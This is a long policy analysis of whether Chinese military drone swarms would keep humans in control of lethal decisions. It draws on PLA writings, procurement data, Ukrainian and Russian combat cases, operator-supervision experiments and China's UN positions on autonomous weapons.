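The proposals could still be applied to swarms. A commander who wanted a swarm to attack without asking would likewise assign it an area and delegate authority beforehand. The July article's phrase about following a superior's intent closely resembles the highest level of autonomy in Chen and Stewart's table. If software rather than an officer applied Shi and Zhao's idea of authority that widens automatically, a swarm could receive permission to attack the moment it lost contact with its operator. At least on paper, an army used to delegating in this way would find it easier to delegate to machines.

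DroneXL reports that American analysts doubt the Party will let even human officers decide. A PLA commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, and a Party committee in the unit oversees major decisions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) contrasts this top-down system with Western armies, where commanders have some freedom to adapt a plan as conditions change. It adds that political filtering of intelligence could leave the PLA's AI systems with sanitized data and an inflated view of Chinese strength.

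Shi and Zhao limit delegation too, writing that strategic and campaign-level operations stay under centralized command and that flexibility has "boundaries". The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears. The reformers want quick decisions within limits set from above, and the skeptics doubt that superiors will delegate in practice.

### What the Party might want from a machine

The Party's insistence on tight control gives it some reason to reject weapons that choose their own targets, though it may not rule them out. A swarm that sank the wrong ship near Taiwan could start a war at a time the leadership had not chosen, and a commissar cannot question an algorithm afterward the way he can question an officer. Defense One lists fitting AI into a centralized control structure among the main challenges for the PLA's investments.

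But a desire for control can also lead leaders to favor machines, because a swarm does not hesitate, defect or use its discretion in ways headquarters dislikes. Leaders who distrust their junior officers may prefer software with fixed instructions from the top to a lieutenant with a Delta terminal. They would then control the instructions very tightly, but no person would judge the individual strikes.

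The Party's interest in control is therefore most likely to affect the start of an operation. Senior officials would surely want to decide whether to launch an armed swarm toward Taiwan, but a Party committee could not discuss in time whether a drone should then attack a particular truck in a convoy. Jamming makes these smaller decisions even harder to control, because it cuts the link after the launch decision and before most of the decisions about targets. The PLA could order drones to hold their fire whenever they lose contact, but nothing in the public writings indicates that it has done so.

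### What the PLA asks companies for

Requests to suppliers can be more specific than essays, because a company has to know what to build. *China's Military AI Wish List* draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to find these requests in a larger set of procurement documents, and used the model to translate them into English. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the analysis against the original Chinese.

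Several requests concern groups of drones. One was for a system to simultaneously control more than 80 airborne assets at distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for data transfer by and within swarms of mixed unmanned vehicles, and for AI to support "collaborative engagements", in which several platforms attack together.

The distance in the first request would make human control harder to maintain. Because of the Earth's curvature, a drone 200 miles from a ground antenna would have to fly at roughly 6,000 meters to stay in direct radio contact. Small drones near the ground would need relay aircraft or satellites, whose links the enemy could also try to jam. A system with that range would therefore need a rule from the beginning for what the drones do when they lose contact, and the published description doesn't mention one.

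In another request, the buyer sought a system to coordinate autonomous platforms, with support for "human or agent scheduling". "Agent" here probably means software, in which case the buyer wanted either a person or a program to be able to allocate the work. Scheduling is close to target assignment, though, and a program that decides which aircraft goes where may have no power to order an attack.

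Most of the requests about targeting concern finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few concern damage assessment. The steps in between, choosing a weapon and attacking, hardly appear in the study's account. One possible explanation is that the PLA leaves these steps to people. Another is that the study focused on sensing, command and communications, and so largely set aside requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, where a demand for automated attack would most likely appear.

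One troubling request sought better recognition of camouflaged personnel, so at least one PLA buyer wanted software to pick out people as well as vehicles. Probasco and colleagues found it among requests for target recognition, and it moves the technology toward the use that the ICRC most wants to ban, although a commander might only want to warn troops of an ambush.

None of the requests that the study describes specifies whether a human must approve a strike. Many ask for "decision support systems", which analyze data and recommend actions, and this implies that someone receives the recommendations. Probasco and colleagues think such systems appeal to the PLA partly because it lacks trust in its officers' decisions.

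That motive makes the human role look fragile. If an army buys software because it expects its officers to judge badly, an officer who rejects the software's advice will have to justify doing so. Approving the advice is safer for the officer's career, so the PLA could keep a person in the loop on every strike with very little human judgment involved.

### Contracts and their limits

A contract is better evidence than a request because it shows that the PLA found a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years to identify the PLA's suppliers. In those notices, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract, and 338 of them won two or more.

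State-owned companies and military-linked research institutions still lead. CETC, which makes the Atlas swarm system, and Norinco were among the three state-owned enterprises with the most contracts. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were firms that reported no state ownership, and together these firms won 764 contracts. The number of awards also rose, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

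The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That is enough to buy software, a study or a prototype, but it would cover little of the cost of equipping a brigade with armed swarms. Neither the requests nor the notices include classified purchases.

A swarm's abilities may come from different companies. Hosford describes a small firm, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, that advertises an AI vision module with "autonomous target recognition" for a 10-inch quadcopter. The firm is probably looking for PLA contracts. A buyer could install the module in a drone that needs permission to strike or in one that doesn't, and the seller might never know which. The supplier's contract is therefore a poor place to look for an approval rule.

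The 9,000 requests include early notices of intent, requests for price quotations and open tenders, and a single project may produce more than one document. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests therefore doesn't give a success rate either.

### What a tender proves

A single request shows only that some part of the PLA wanted something, but repeated requests for similar things, such as the many for tracking ships, are good evidence of a priority. Most requests in the CSET collection have small budgets, and many have deadlines of three to six months, so they look like experiments. Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether the proposals led to workable systems or whether the PLA adopted any. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

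Outside readers also have to rely on CSET's description of the documents, which are no longer available online. The researchers don't cite individual documents because of their sensitivity, so nobody else can readily check whether a request for "control" of 80 aircraft also discussed the operator elsewhere in the text.

Press accounts have made the systems China's military wants sound more like systems it already has. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports on a Foreign Affairs article by the same researchers and lists "autonomous decision-making systems" among the things Beijing is experimenting with. That phrase could equally describe a weapon that picks its own targets or a program that recommends how to allocate supplies.

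The absence of an approval requirement is weak evidence either way, because a unit that wants a better sonar algorithm or a sturdier radio network has no reason to tell the supplier who will authorize an attack. The specification for a complete armed swarm would be more informative, because the supplier has to build the control screen and program the drones' response to jamming. A clause that kept warheads locked until an operator confirmed the target would be strong evidence of a human in the loop, while one that required drones to continue attacking new targets after losing their link would be strong evidence against it.

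Any such specification is probably either classified or held by a state-owned company that didn't need a public tender. The best place to look for a partial, public one may be the requests for robots and autonomous vehicles that CSET set aside and plans to analyze separately.

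## What combat use and supervision experiments show about human control

No public report describes a Chinese drone swarm in combat. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls Beijing's effort to learn from Ukraine the most systematic of any outside power, but says it is limited because China isn't fighting in the war. Evidence about how people control swarms in practice therefore has to come from other armies, mainly Ukraine's, and from experiments in which people watch simulated drones or take advice from software.

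Drone swarms have only a short combat record, even outside China. In 2021, Israeli military officials told local media that they had used a swarm of small drones to find and attack militants in Gaza, but the military seems to have said nothing about swarming since. To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a reprint of a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report, describes Ukrainian attacks that analysts called the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat.

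### Three drones and three people

The Ukrainian attacks use software from a company called Swarmer. In a common mission, one reconnaissance drone and two bombers attack a Russian trench. The reconnaissance drone maps a route, and the bombers then decide between themselves which will drop its bombs and when.

The Journal's account leaves some doubt about who makes the engagement decision. The operator gives the drones a zone to search and a command to engage once they spot an enemy position. If the operator gives that command before takeoff, the software decides what counts as an enemy position, and the three drones together are an autonomous weapon system. If the operator gives it after seeing the trench, a human is in the loop. The second reading is more likely. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a newsletter article based on the Journal's report, describes an operator who orders strikes on targets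 marked in the reconnaissance drone's video. Swarmer says that a human makes the final decision, and *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) says the same. However, Swarmer has an interest in this reading, and Fink and Westlake develop such systems themselves.

After the order, the software picks the bomber by distance, battery power and remaining munitions, and the attack continues until the drones detect that the target has been destroyed. Each bomber can carry up to 25 small bombs, so a single approval could cover as many as 50. If soldiers climbed out of the trench to surrender after the first bomb, the operator would have to abort the mission. But the operator can apparently transmit to the swarm only once a minute, to make jamming harder, so an abort order could arrive almost 60 seconds late.

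These missions need a planner, an operator and a navigator instead of the nine people the same work would otherwise take, but that is still one crew member per drone. The officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times usually flew three drones and knew of others who had flown eight. Swarmer had tested 25. At one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network.

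A year later, Ukraine's combat swarms were still small and neither side had autonomous swarms at scale, according to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026). Fink and Westlake credit Swarmer's software with supporting more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but that total could include missions in which a single drone used the software to navigate.

Larger drone attacks in the Russia-Ukraine war provide little evidence about swarms. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed attack drones at once, but Militarnyi points out that they generally follow assigned routes and that there is no public sign of them dividing up targets in flight. In June 2025, after 18 months of planning, Ukraine used 117 drones against Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb, but those drones did not act as a collective either.

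Two other Ukrainian systems show how much work software can take over while a person keeps the decision. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defense minister, announced a successful combat test of an interceptor that automates 95 percent of shooting down a Shahed drone. The remaining 5 percent includes the decision to engage. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that the operator selects the target on a screen and clicks once, after which the interceptor flies to the target and homes in by itself.

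The second system carries cargo. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map, the software plans routes for the whole group, and the operator flies each drone by hand only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. An armed version would let the operator look properly at every target, but the drones would have to arrive one after another, which would not suit a swarm that must arrive together to overwhelm a ship's defenses.

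### The test near Bakhmut

The ten-drone attack near Bakhmut is the best-known case of drones killing without human approval, but the only source for it is the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. In June 2026 he told *New Scientist* that it was a test, done around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar. In "Terminator mode", the quadcopters cut their radio link, so nobody could watch their video or call them back. They searched with onboard AI and attacked what they found. Ukrainian crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

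If the account is accurate, no human was in the loop once the link went down. People had still chosen the area, presumably believing that everyone in it was a Russian soldier. That assumption is safer in a heavily contested part of the front than in a town, but it does not protect a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender.

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that such killings have happened. Kokhanovskyy made them at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), and Kyiv has not confirmed them. A drone maker may want to advertise what drones can do, but the story is awkward for Ukraine, whose Defense Ministry now prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify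 targets in the final stage. It is unclear whether that rule existed in 2024.

The later flights could show what the drones had hit, but not what the software had identified it as. Ten drones reportedly hit about three targets, and the account doesn't explain what happened to the other drones, which may have missed, found nothing or struck the same truck as another drone. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that attacks of this kind may leave no operator logs or video to check. It also calls the ten drones a small swarm, but the published account doesn't show that they shared information, so they could have been ten separate autonomous weapons launched together.

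The word "mode" suggests that the same drones could also fly with a person in charge. Kokhanovskyy has since started building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that requires people only at the last step "for now", according to an earlier item in Small Wars Journal (2026).

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

There is much better evidence for the Russian attack of July 6, 2026, which killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In the *New York Times* report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and each contained an Nvidia minicomputer costing a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so investigators could look at its stored terrain images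 and the code listing the target types it was trained to attack.

Most of this comes from one side in the war. But *Times* reporters photographed the minicomputers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Meduza also reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. So they were probably not a swarm, unless they coordinated without radio.

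The phrase "guided entirely by AI" describes the drone's flight better than it describes the decision to attack. People sent the drone to a particular gas station, where it chose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks. That choice makes it an autonomous weapon, but one confined to a much smaller area than a valley or a city.

The drone hit a wall before it reached the gas station, so the immediate cause was a navigation failure. Nothing suggests that the software mistook the victims for propane tanks. The drone had no remote pilot who could intervene. A pilot might have hit the same wall, but one who saw people nearby could also have chosen to turn away.

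More human control might not have saved anyone, however, because people had chosen to attack a gas station in a city. Local air defense officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centers. Requiring a person to approve each strike protects civilians only if that person wants to avoid harming them.

### Keeping track of many drones

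There are few measurements of how well people supervise drones in war, because nobody records what operators fail to notice. Experiments can measure some of this, though their tasks are much simpler than combat.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) uses a basic test to study how many moving objects a person can keep in mind. Participants watch a seven-second clip of drones in four colors flocking across a map. One drone disappears, and participants have to name its color and rate their mental effort from 1 to 7. The researchers repeat this with swarms of different sizes. A participant who noticed nothing would guess correctly a quarter of the time, so a score of 40 percent would be poor. The researchers acknowledge that real software could often flag a lost drone automatically.

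They also assume that an operator's performance depends partly on the size of the previous swarm. Fifty drones may overwhelm someone who has just watched 10 but be a relief after 100. This matters for a force that launches swarms from trucks, because a second truck could double an operator's swarm within minutes.

*FleetScape* (2026) comes closer to real supervision. Drone pilots oversee simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones that inspect buildings. They launch and reroute drones, fly some by hand, and deal with GPS errors and collision warnings. The experimenters occasionally freeze the simulation to test the pilots' perception, such as which buildings have a drone working on them, and their comprehension, such as why a particular drone has stopped. Approving a strike depends on comprehension, and an operator can easily fail those questions while passing the ones on perception.

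In this simulation, the chance of GPS errors rises in proportion to fleet size. If that held for 200 drones, the operator would face about 13 times as many errors as with 15, and dealing with lost drones would leave less time to look at targets.

Software can reduce the work of giving orders without reducing the work of checking results. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator types one sentence and a language model plans search routes for up to five drones. More drones don't require more typing, but the system can still return dozens of images for the operator to inspect. Each additional drone also saves less time than the one before. In the paper's example, two drones finish a search in about 426 seconds and three in about 393, so the third saves about 33 seconds while adding more images to inspect.

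In six missions, the system also made an error that no operator could have corrected. A drone flew over the incident it was looking for, but the image-checking software did not report it. An operator who sees only what the software reports can reject a false alarm but can't add something the software missed. In an armed swarm, a launcher that goes unreported survives, but if the software misses an ambulance parked beside a launcher, the operator may approve a strike that kills the people inside. The researchers ran each configuration once and used no human participants, so they treat all their statements about operators as hypotheses.

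### Accepting the machine's advice

An operator who sees every target may still trust the software too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite good reasons to doubt it. They call the opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, algorithm aversion.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the two tendencies in people from the US Military Academy and members of the general public. Participants decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practice five times with immediate feedback and no time limit, then face ten cases in which the features are partly or fully obscured, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each. After they give a first answer, an AI makes a recommendation, with high or low confidence, that may be right or wrong.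 Someone who abandons a correct answer for a wrong recommendation shows automation bias.

The experiment is probably an easier test than a swarm operator would face. Participants commit to their own answer before they see the advice, so they have a judgment to defend. A swarm operator would usually see the picture already labeled "launcher". Participants also judge one aircraft at a time, and even the shorter limit of 7 seconds is several times what an operator would have for each object when approving targets in large groups.

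The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. People paid by the task have an incentive to work quickly. Three studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found none also gave experts tasks that suited them.

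So training and a stake in the result seem to help. But swarm developers advertise that their software reduces the need for expertise. Defense One (2025) reports that Swarmer's approach may let ordinary soldiers replace highly trained pilots, since the soldiers need only outline a mission. An army that did this would save on training, but it would have less expert people checking the software.

Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that "human in the loop" is a nonsensical argument because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. The pressure is real, but the survey suggests that he goes too far. If experts doing familiar work can resist bad advice, human review has some value, at least when they have time for it. The survey did not cover soldiers under fire, and Hoskins may well be right about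 an operator with a second or two per target.

### From 15 drones to 200

A PLA operator with 200 drones would be far outside the range of this evidence. That is 25 times the largest combat swarm the Ukrainian officer mentioned and more than 13 times the largest fleet in *FleetScape*. State television's 200-drone claim, as Asia Society reports it, includes no error rate. The Pentagon's earlier OFFSET program aimed to have one pilot steer 250 drones through a mock city, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. That goal concerned steering, so it is little evidence of how well the pilot would judge targets.

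The number of engagement decisions per minute matters more than the number of drones, since many of the 200 would be scouting or in reserve. A well-designed PLA system could hide most of the routine work from operators and present each target clearly. The PLA could also train its operators for months, which no laboratory does with its volunteers.

Pressures absent from the experiments above would also make a PLA operator's job harder. The operator may be tired or in danger, the enemy will use decoys and jamming, and a superior may ask why the operator refused a target that the software recommended. The experiments' results can't supply an error rate for the PLA, but they do show what to ask about its operators: how much they see, whether they judge a target before or after the software makes its recommendation, and what happens to them if they refuse.

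Swarmer's crews in Ukraine show that software can divide up an attack without choosing the target, so China could build effective small swarms and still keep a human in the loop. The reported Bakhmut test suggests that an army can also take the human out of the loop for a particular operation if it thinks the area is safe enough. China could choose to use its drones either way.

### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

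Some experts argue that weapons should be required to have AI. According to Kramer, they reason that an AI weapon can make a decision just before it strikes, while an ordinary shell or unguided bomb has no information about what it will hit. Machines also don't get tired, frightened or angry. If the realistic alternative to sending a swarm into a village is shelling it, even mediocre software might kill fewer civilians.

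The strongest argument for autonomy is the comparison with artillery. The argument is much weaker when autonomy is compared with a person watching a drone's video, who can also see what is there before striking. AI clearly helps drones hit targets. UNITED24 Media reports success rates of up to 95 percent for Ukrainian interceptor drones with AI assistance. But that figure measures how often the drones bring down their targets, and an incoming Shahed is among the easiest targets to classify, so the figure doesn't show that software is better than people at deciding what to attack.

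Critics often point to Lavender, a program that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to rate how likely individuals were to be militants. Citing *+972 Magazine*, Gordon (2026) writes in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* that the military approved it two weeks into the war, although a random sample had shown a 10 percent error rate. Its list grew to more than 37,000 people, of whom about 3,700 would have been wrongly included at that rate. Israel's military disputes such accounts. Lavender nominated targets, but people still ordered the strikes, so the case is a better argument against careless approval than against autonomous weapons. It still suggests that an army at war may knowingly accept a high error rate.

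Accuracy figures are also easy to misread, because the number of mistakes depends on what else is in the area. Suppose a valley contains 10 missile launchers and 990 civilian trucks, and the software recognizes 99 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of trucks. It will flag about 10 launchers and about 10 trucks, so about half of its targets will be civilian even though it is "99 percent accurate." A careful operator who caught eight of the ten trucks would leave two on the list, but one who approved every target would leave all ten. Over open sea with no civilian ships, the same software would cause hardly any of these mistakes.

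To settle the question, researchers would have to show the same realistic scenes to people alone, software alone and people assisted by software, then count how often each chose a wrong target. The combat reports contain no such comparison. Zaporizhzhia is only one failure, with no count of how many similar drones flew as intended, and piloted weapons have killed far more Ukrainian civilians. Software quite plausibly already does as well as a hurried operator when the targets are distinctive military objects away from civilians, but there is much less reason to believe this when the targets are people or vehicles that civilians also use.

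An average error rate would not show how the errors are distributed. A pilot who mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher destroys one truck and may learn from it, but two hundred drones with the same target profile can all make that mistake on the same afternoon. Errors also depend heavily on the information people give the drones before launch. Fink and Westlake, who want NATO to adopt these systems quickly, warn that there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence once communications start to fail, and that autonomy can speed up the consequences.

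## What China's government has said and committed to

Since 2016, China has set out its position on autonomous weapons in papers for UN meetings. The most important are a 2021 paper on military AI and a 2022 paper that divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Neither mentions drone swarms, so readers have to judge from the wording whether a particular swarm would be allowed. The papers describe what China thinks countries should do, but they are not treaties or orders to the PLA.

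### The 2018 call for a ban on use

In December 2016, China supported a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, modeled on the CCW protocol that bans blinding lasers. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that China omitted that support from its next paper, in April 2018, and asked only for full consideration of how general legal norms apply. But a few days later, on April 13, the Chinese delegation in Geneva said it wanted to negotiate a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

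The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, added China to its list of states that support a ban, which then numbered 26. When campaigners asked for details, the Chinese delegation replied that it supported banning use but not development or production, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). Even so, China had gone further than the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council (France, Russia, Britain and the United States), which all rejected any move to negotiate new law at that meeting.

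The weakness of a ban on use alone is that the PLA could still build a fully autonomous swarm, buy it in quantity and train with it, and nobody would learn whether China meant to keep the rule until a war began. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 similarly banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and several countries kept large stockpiles for decades. In fairness to China, CCW protocols usually work this way. The protocol on blinding lasers bans their use and transfer but does not ban developing or producing them.

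On the day of the Geneva statement, China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania took the timing as a sign that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons. That seems right, although the contest didn't conflict with the proposed ban, which would have applied only to using them.

### The 2021 promise of human control

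China's strongest language on human control is in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). In it, the ministry calls for weapon systems to stay under human control and for efforts to let people suspend them at any time. It also wants countries to treat humans as ultimately responsible, train operators, and avoid premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences.

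Of these, suspension at any time is the hardest for a swarm to meet, and a swarm that kept attacking after losing its communications link would not meet it. But the ministry asks only for efforts, so fitting better antennas would count even if the enemy then jammed them.

The rest of the ministry's statement is easier to satisfy. The ministry doesn't define control or mention approval of individual strikes, so an operator who launches a swarm, watches it and can recall it would probably meet the requirement for control. This supervisory role is called a human "on the loop", and Kania noted in 2018 that the PLA seemed fairly comfortable with it. The requirement for human responsibility is even easier to meet, because it doesn't limit what the software may decide.

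### Five features of an unacceptable weapon

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is more precise. It gives five basic characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload and means
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire process of executing a task
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the operation once it has started
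- indiscriminate killing, meaning that the device kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that the device learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations

China proposes that countries work toward a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics. It considers highly autonomous weapons acceptable if they are "always under human control", can be suspended by people at any time, and comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Each country would decide for itself how to regulate these weapons.

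The April 2018 paper listed the five features in nearly the same words, but it used them to define all lethal autonomous weapons, so anything that lacked one of them fell outside the talks. China later made its position stricter, at least on paper, by adding a second category with its own conditions.

The ban itself stayed just as narrow, because a weapon escapes it by lacking any one feature. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and China would ban one of them. Suppose an engineer had built a drone with all five. Adding a stop command would take it out of the ban. So would freezing its software before launch, programming it to spare some kinds of target, or having an operator redirect it once during the flight. An ordinary antipersonnel mine would escape too. It is lethal, works without an operator, can't be called off and kills whoever steps on it, but it never learns anything.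 (Other treaties restrict mines.)

China writes that the characteristics should include the five but are "not limited to" them. If a weapon must have every feature on the list to be banned, adding features would narrow the ban. The phrase would widen the ban only if a new feature were enough by itself to get a weapon banned, and China doesn't suggest that. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners who monitor the talks, describes the five features "as a package", which fits the text.

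Two of the features also describe weapons that armies don't want. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would endanger the troops who launched it, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Few commanders would want a weapon that taught itself unexpected abilities in flight, since nobody could have tested those abilities.

### The test applied to three swarms

None of the three swarms below has all five features. The second and third are assumed to consist of armed drones with fixed software that attack only objects matching a stored profile, such as missile launchers.

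| Feature | Hawk-trained defenders | 200 drones with a stop command | Drones that keep attacking after link loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention throughout | Yes, in the simulation | Depends on the operator | Depends on when the task began |
| No way to stop it | Unknown | No | Yes, once the link is gone |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | No |
| Learning beyond expectations | No sign of it | No | No |

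The hawk-trained defenders from Beihang University are the easiest case. Their targets were uncrewed aircraft in a simulation, and a real version might destroy them by ramming, without explosives. The defenders selected the most vulnerable enemy aircraft rather than attacking regardless of target. Engineers trained them before flight, and the retellings of the patent don't suggest that they learn new abilities while flying.

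For a swarm of 200 drones, the stop command alone is enough to avoid the ban, even if the operator could not realistically use it. The operator might have a second or two to notice that one drone is diving at a fuel truck, and the swarm would still count as one that a person can terminate.

A swarm may not meet China's definition of autonomy even if its operator makes no engagement decisions. The definition requires the absence of human intervention during the *entire* process of executing a task. If an operator moves the edge of the search area ten minutes into the flight, a human has intervened, even if the software then chooses and attacks every target. Launching the swarm can hardly count as intervention, because someone launches every weapon and none would then qualify.

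The third swarm comes closest to being banned. If jamming cuts the link 20 minutes into an hour-long flight and the drones keep finding and attacking launchers, nobody can intervene or stop them for the last 40 minutes. China could still argue that the operator had control for part of the task and could have terminated the operation when it started. Even if China conceded both points, the ban wouldn't cover the swarm, because it attacks only launchers and doesn't learn. A mistaken strike on a fuel truck wouldn't change that, because the swarm is still designed to distinguish targets even if it misidentifies one.

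Weapons already used in Ukraine would also pass. Nobody could call back the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, but Russia had programmed it to look for particular types of object, and no account of the wreckage suggests that it learned in flight.

### Weapons that fit neither category

Under China's paper, a weapon can fall outside the ban without qualifying as acceptable. The swarm that keeps attacking after link loss, for example, fails the conditions for acceptable weapons because it isn't always under human control and people can't suspend it whenever they choose. China doesn't explain what should happen to weapons that are neither banned nor acceptable.

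The 200-drone swarm could move into the gap during a flight. It would be acceptable while its stop command worked, provided that its attacks also complied with the law, but not once jamming blocked the command. It would come much closer to China's standard if its designers made the drones turn back or hold their fire at that point. Under a literal reading of the 2022 paper, then, Chinese swarms may not keep attacking after losing contact with their operator. The public films and researchers' statements about these swarms mention no such restriction.

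China also leaves unclear whether reconnaissance is part of the "killing chain". It argues that autonomy raises no humanitarian concerns outside that chain, and gives reconnaissance drones as an example. Two paragraphs later, it defines the chain as observation, orientation, decision and action, which would include the observation that reconnaissance drones carry out. In a swarm, a scout that wrongly reports a bus as a troop carrier may cause a strike on it, and in the university test shown on state television, a scout could itself switch to attacking.

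China also asks negotiators to distinguish weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people, and defensive weapons from offensive ones. The ICRC considers the first distinction crucial. But China uses neither distinction to define its two categories, so the same test applies to a swarm that attacks infantry and one that intercepts drones.

### Abstentions at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and China has mostly abstained. China was one of eight countries that abstained when the Assembly's disarmament committee first voted, in 2023, and Russia and India were among the five that voted no, Computer Weekly reported. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on December 22 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024).

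The Assembly adopted a second resolution in December 2024, by 166 to 3. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists China among the 15 abstainers, along with India, Israel and Ukraine, and notes that many of the states that voted no or abstained have invested heavily in military AI. A third resolution passed on December 1, 2025, by 164 to 6. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained again, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In 2026, 163 states backed a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

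China may have abstained because it wants to keep the subject within the CCW, where any state can block a decision. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted days before the December vote, calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum". But this explains the 2025 abstention only in part, because that year's resolution called on the CCW's own members to work toward completing the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. China had asked for negotiations on a CCW protocol in 2018, so it could have voted yes without changing its position on the forum.

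A disagreement about content may matter more. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that both human rights law and the law of war apply to autonomous weapons. China's papers of 2021, 2022 and 2025 mention the law of war and "other applicable" international law, without naming human rights law. China also wants to ban only weapons with five features, so it has reason to hesitate over negotiations in which most participants want to ban more.

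On the same day in 2025, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. China neither opposed it nor abstained, so it either voted yes or didn't vote. The resolution called for little beyond informal exchanges in Geneva.

### From endorsement to refusal at the REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, produce non-binding documents for countries to endorse. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, China endorsed the first document, at The Hague in 2023, but not the second, in Seoul in 2024, or the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States endorsed the first two but not the third.

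Many other countries also did not sign the declaration in A Coruña. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed that day, and the number had reached 40 by late February. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. He also said that Russia and China were "moving very fast".

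The refusal is a little puzzling, because the 2026 document called for national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout the life of an AI system, and China's 2021 paper asks for nearly the same thing. China may have objected to other passages or to the forum. In 2021 it called for a universal international regime, whereas REAIM is a voluntary group led by two American allies. Since endorsement would not have bound China legally, the refusal is only weak evidence about what the PLA intends to do with its swarms. China has endorsed neither of the two most recent texts.

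### Human control over nuclear weapons

China has made one unusually clear commitment to human control, but it concerns nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment is political and has no provisions for inspections or penalties.

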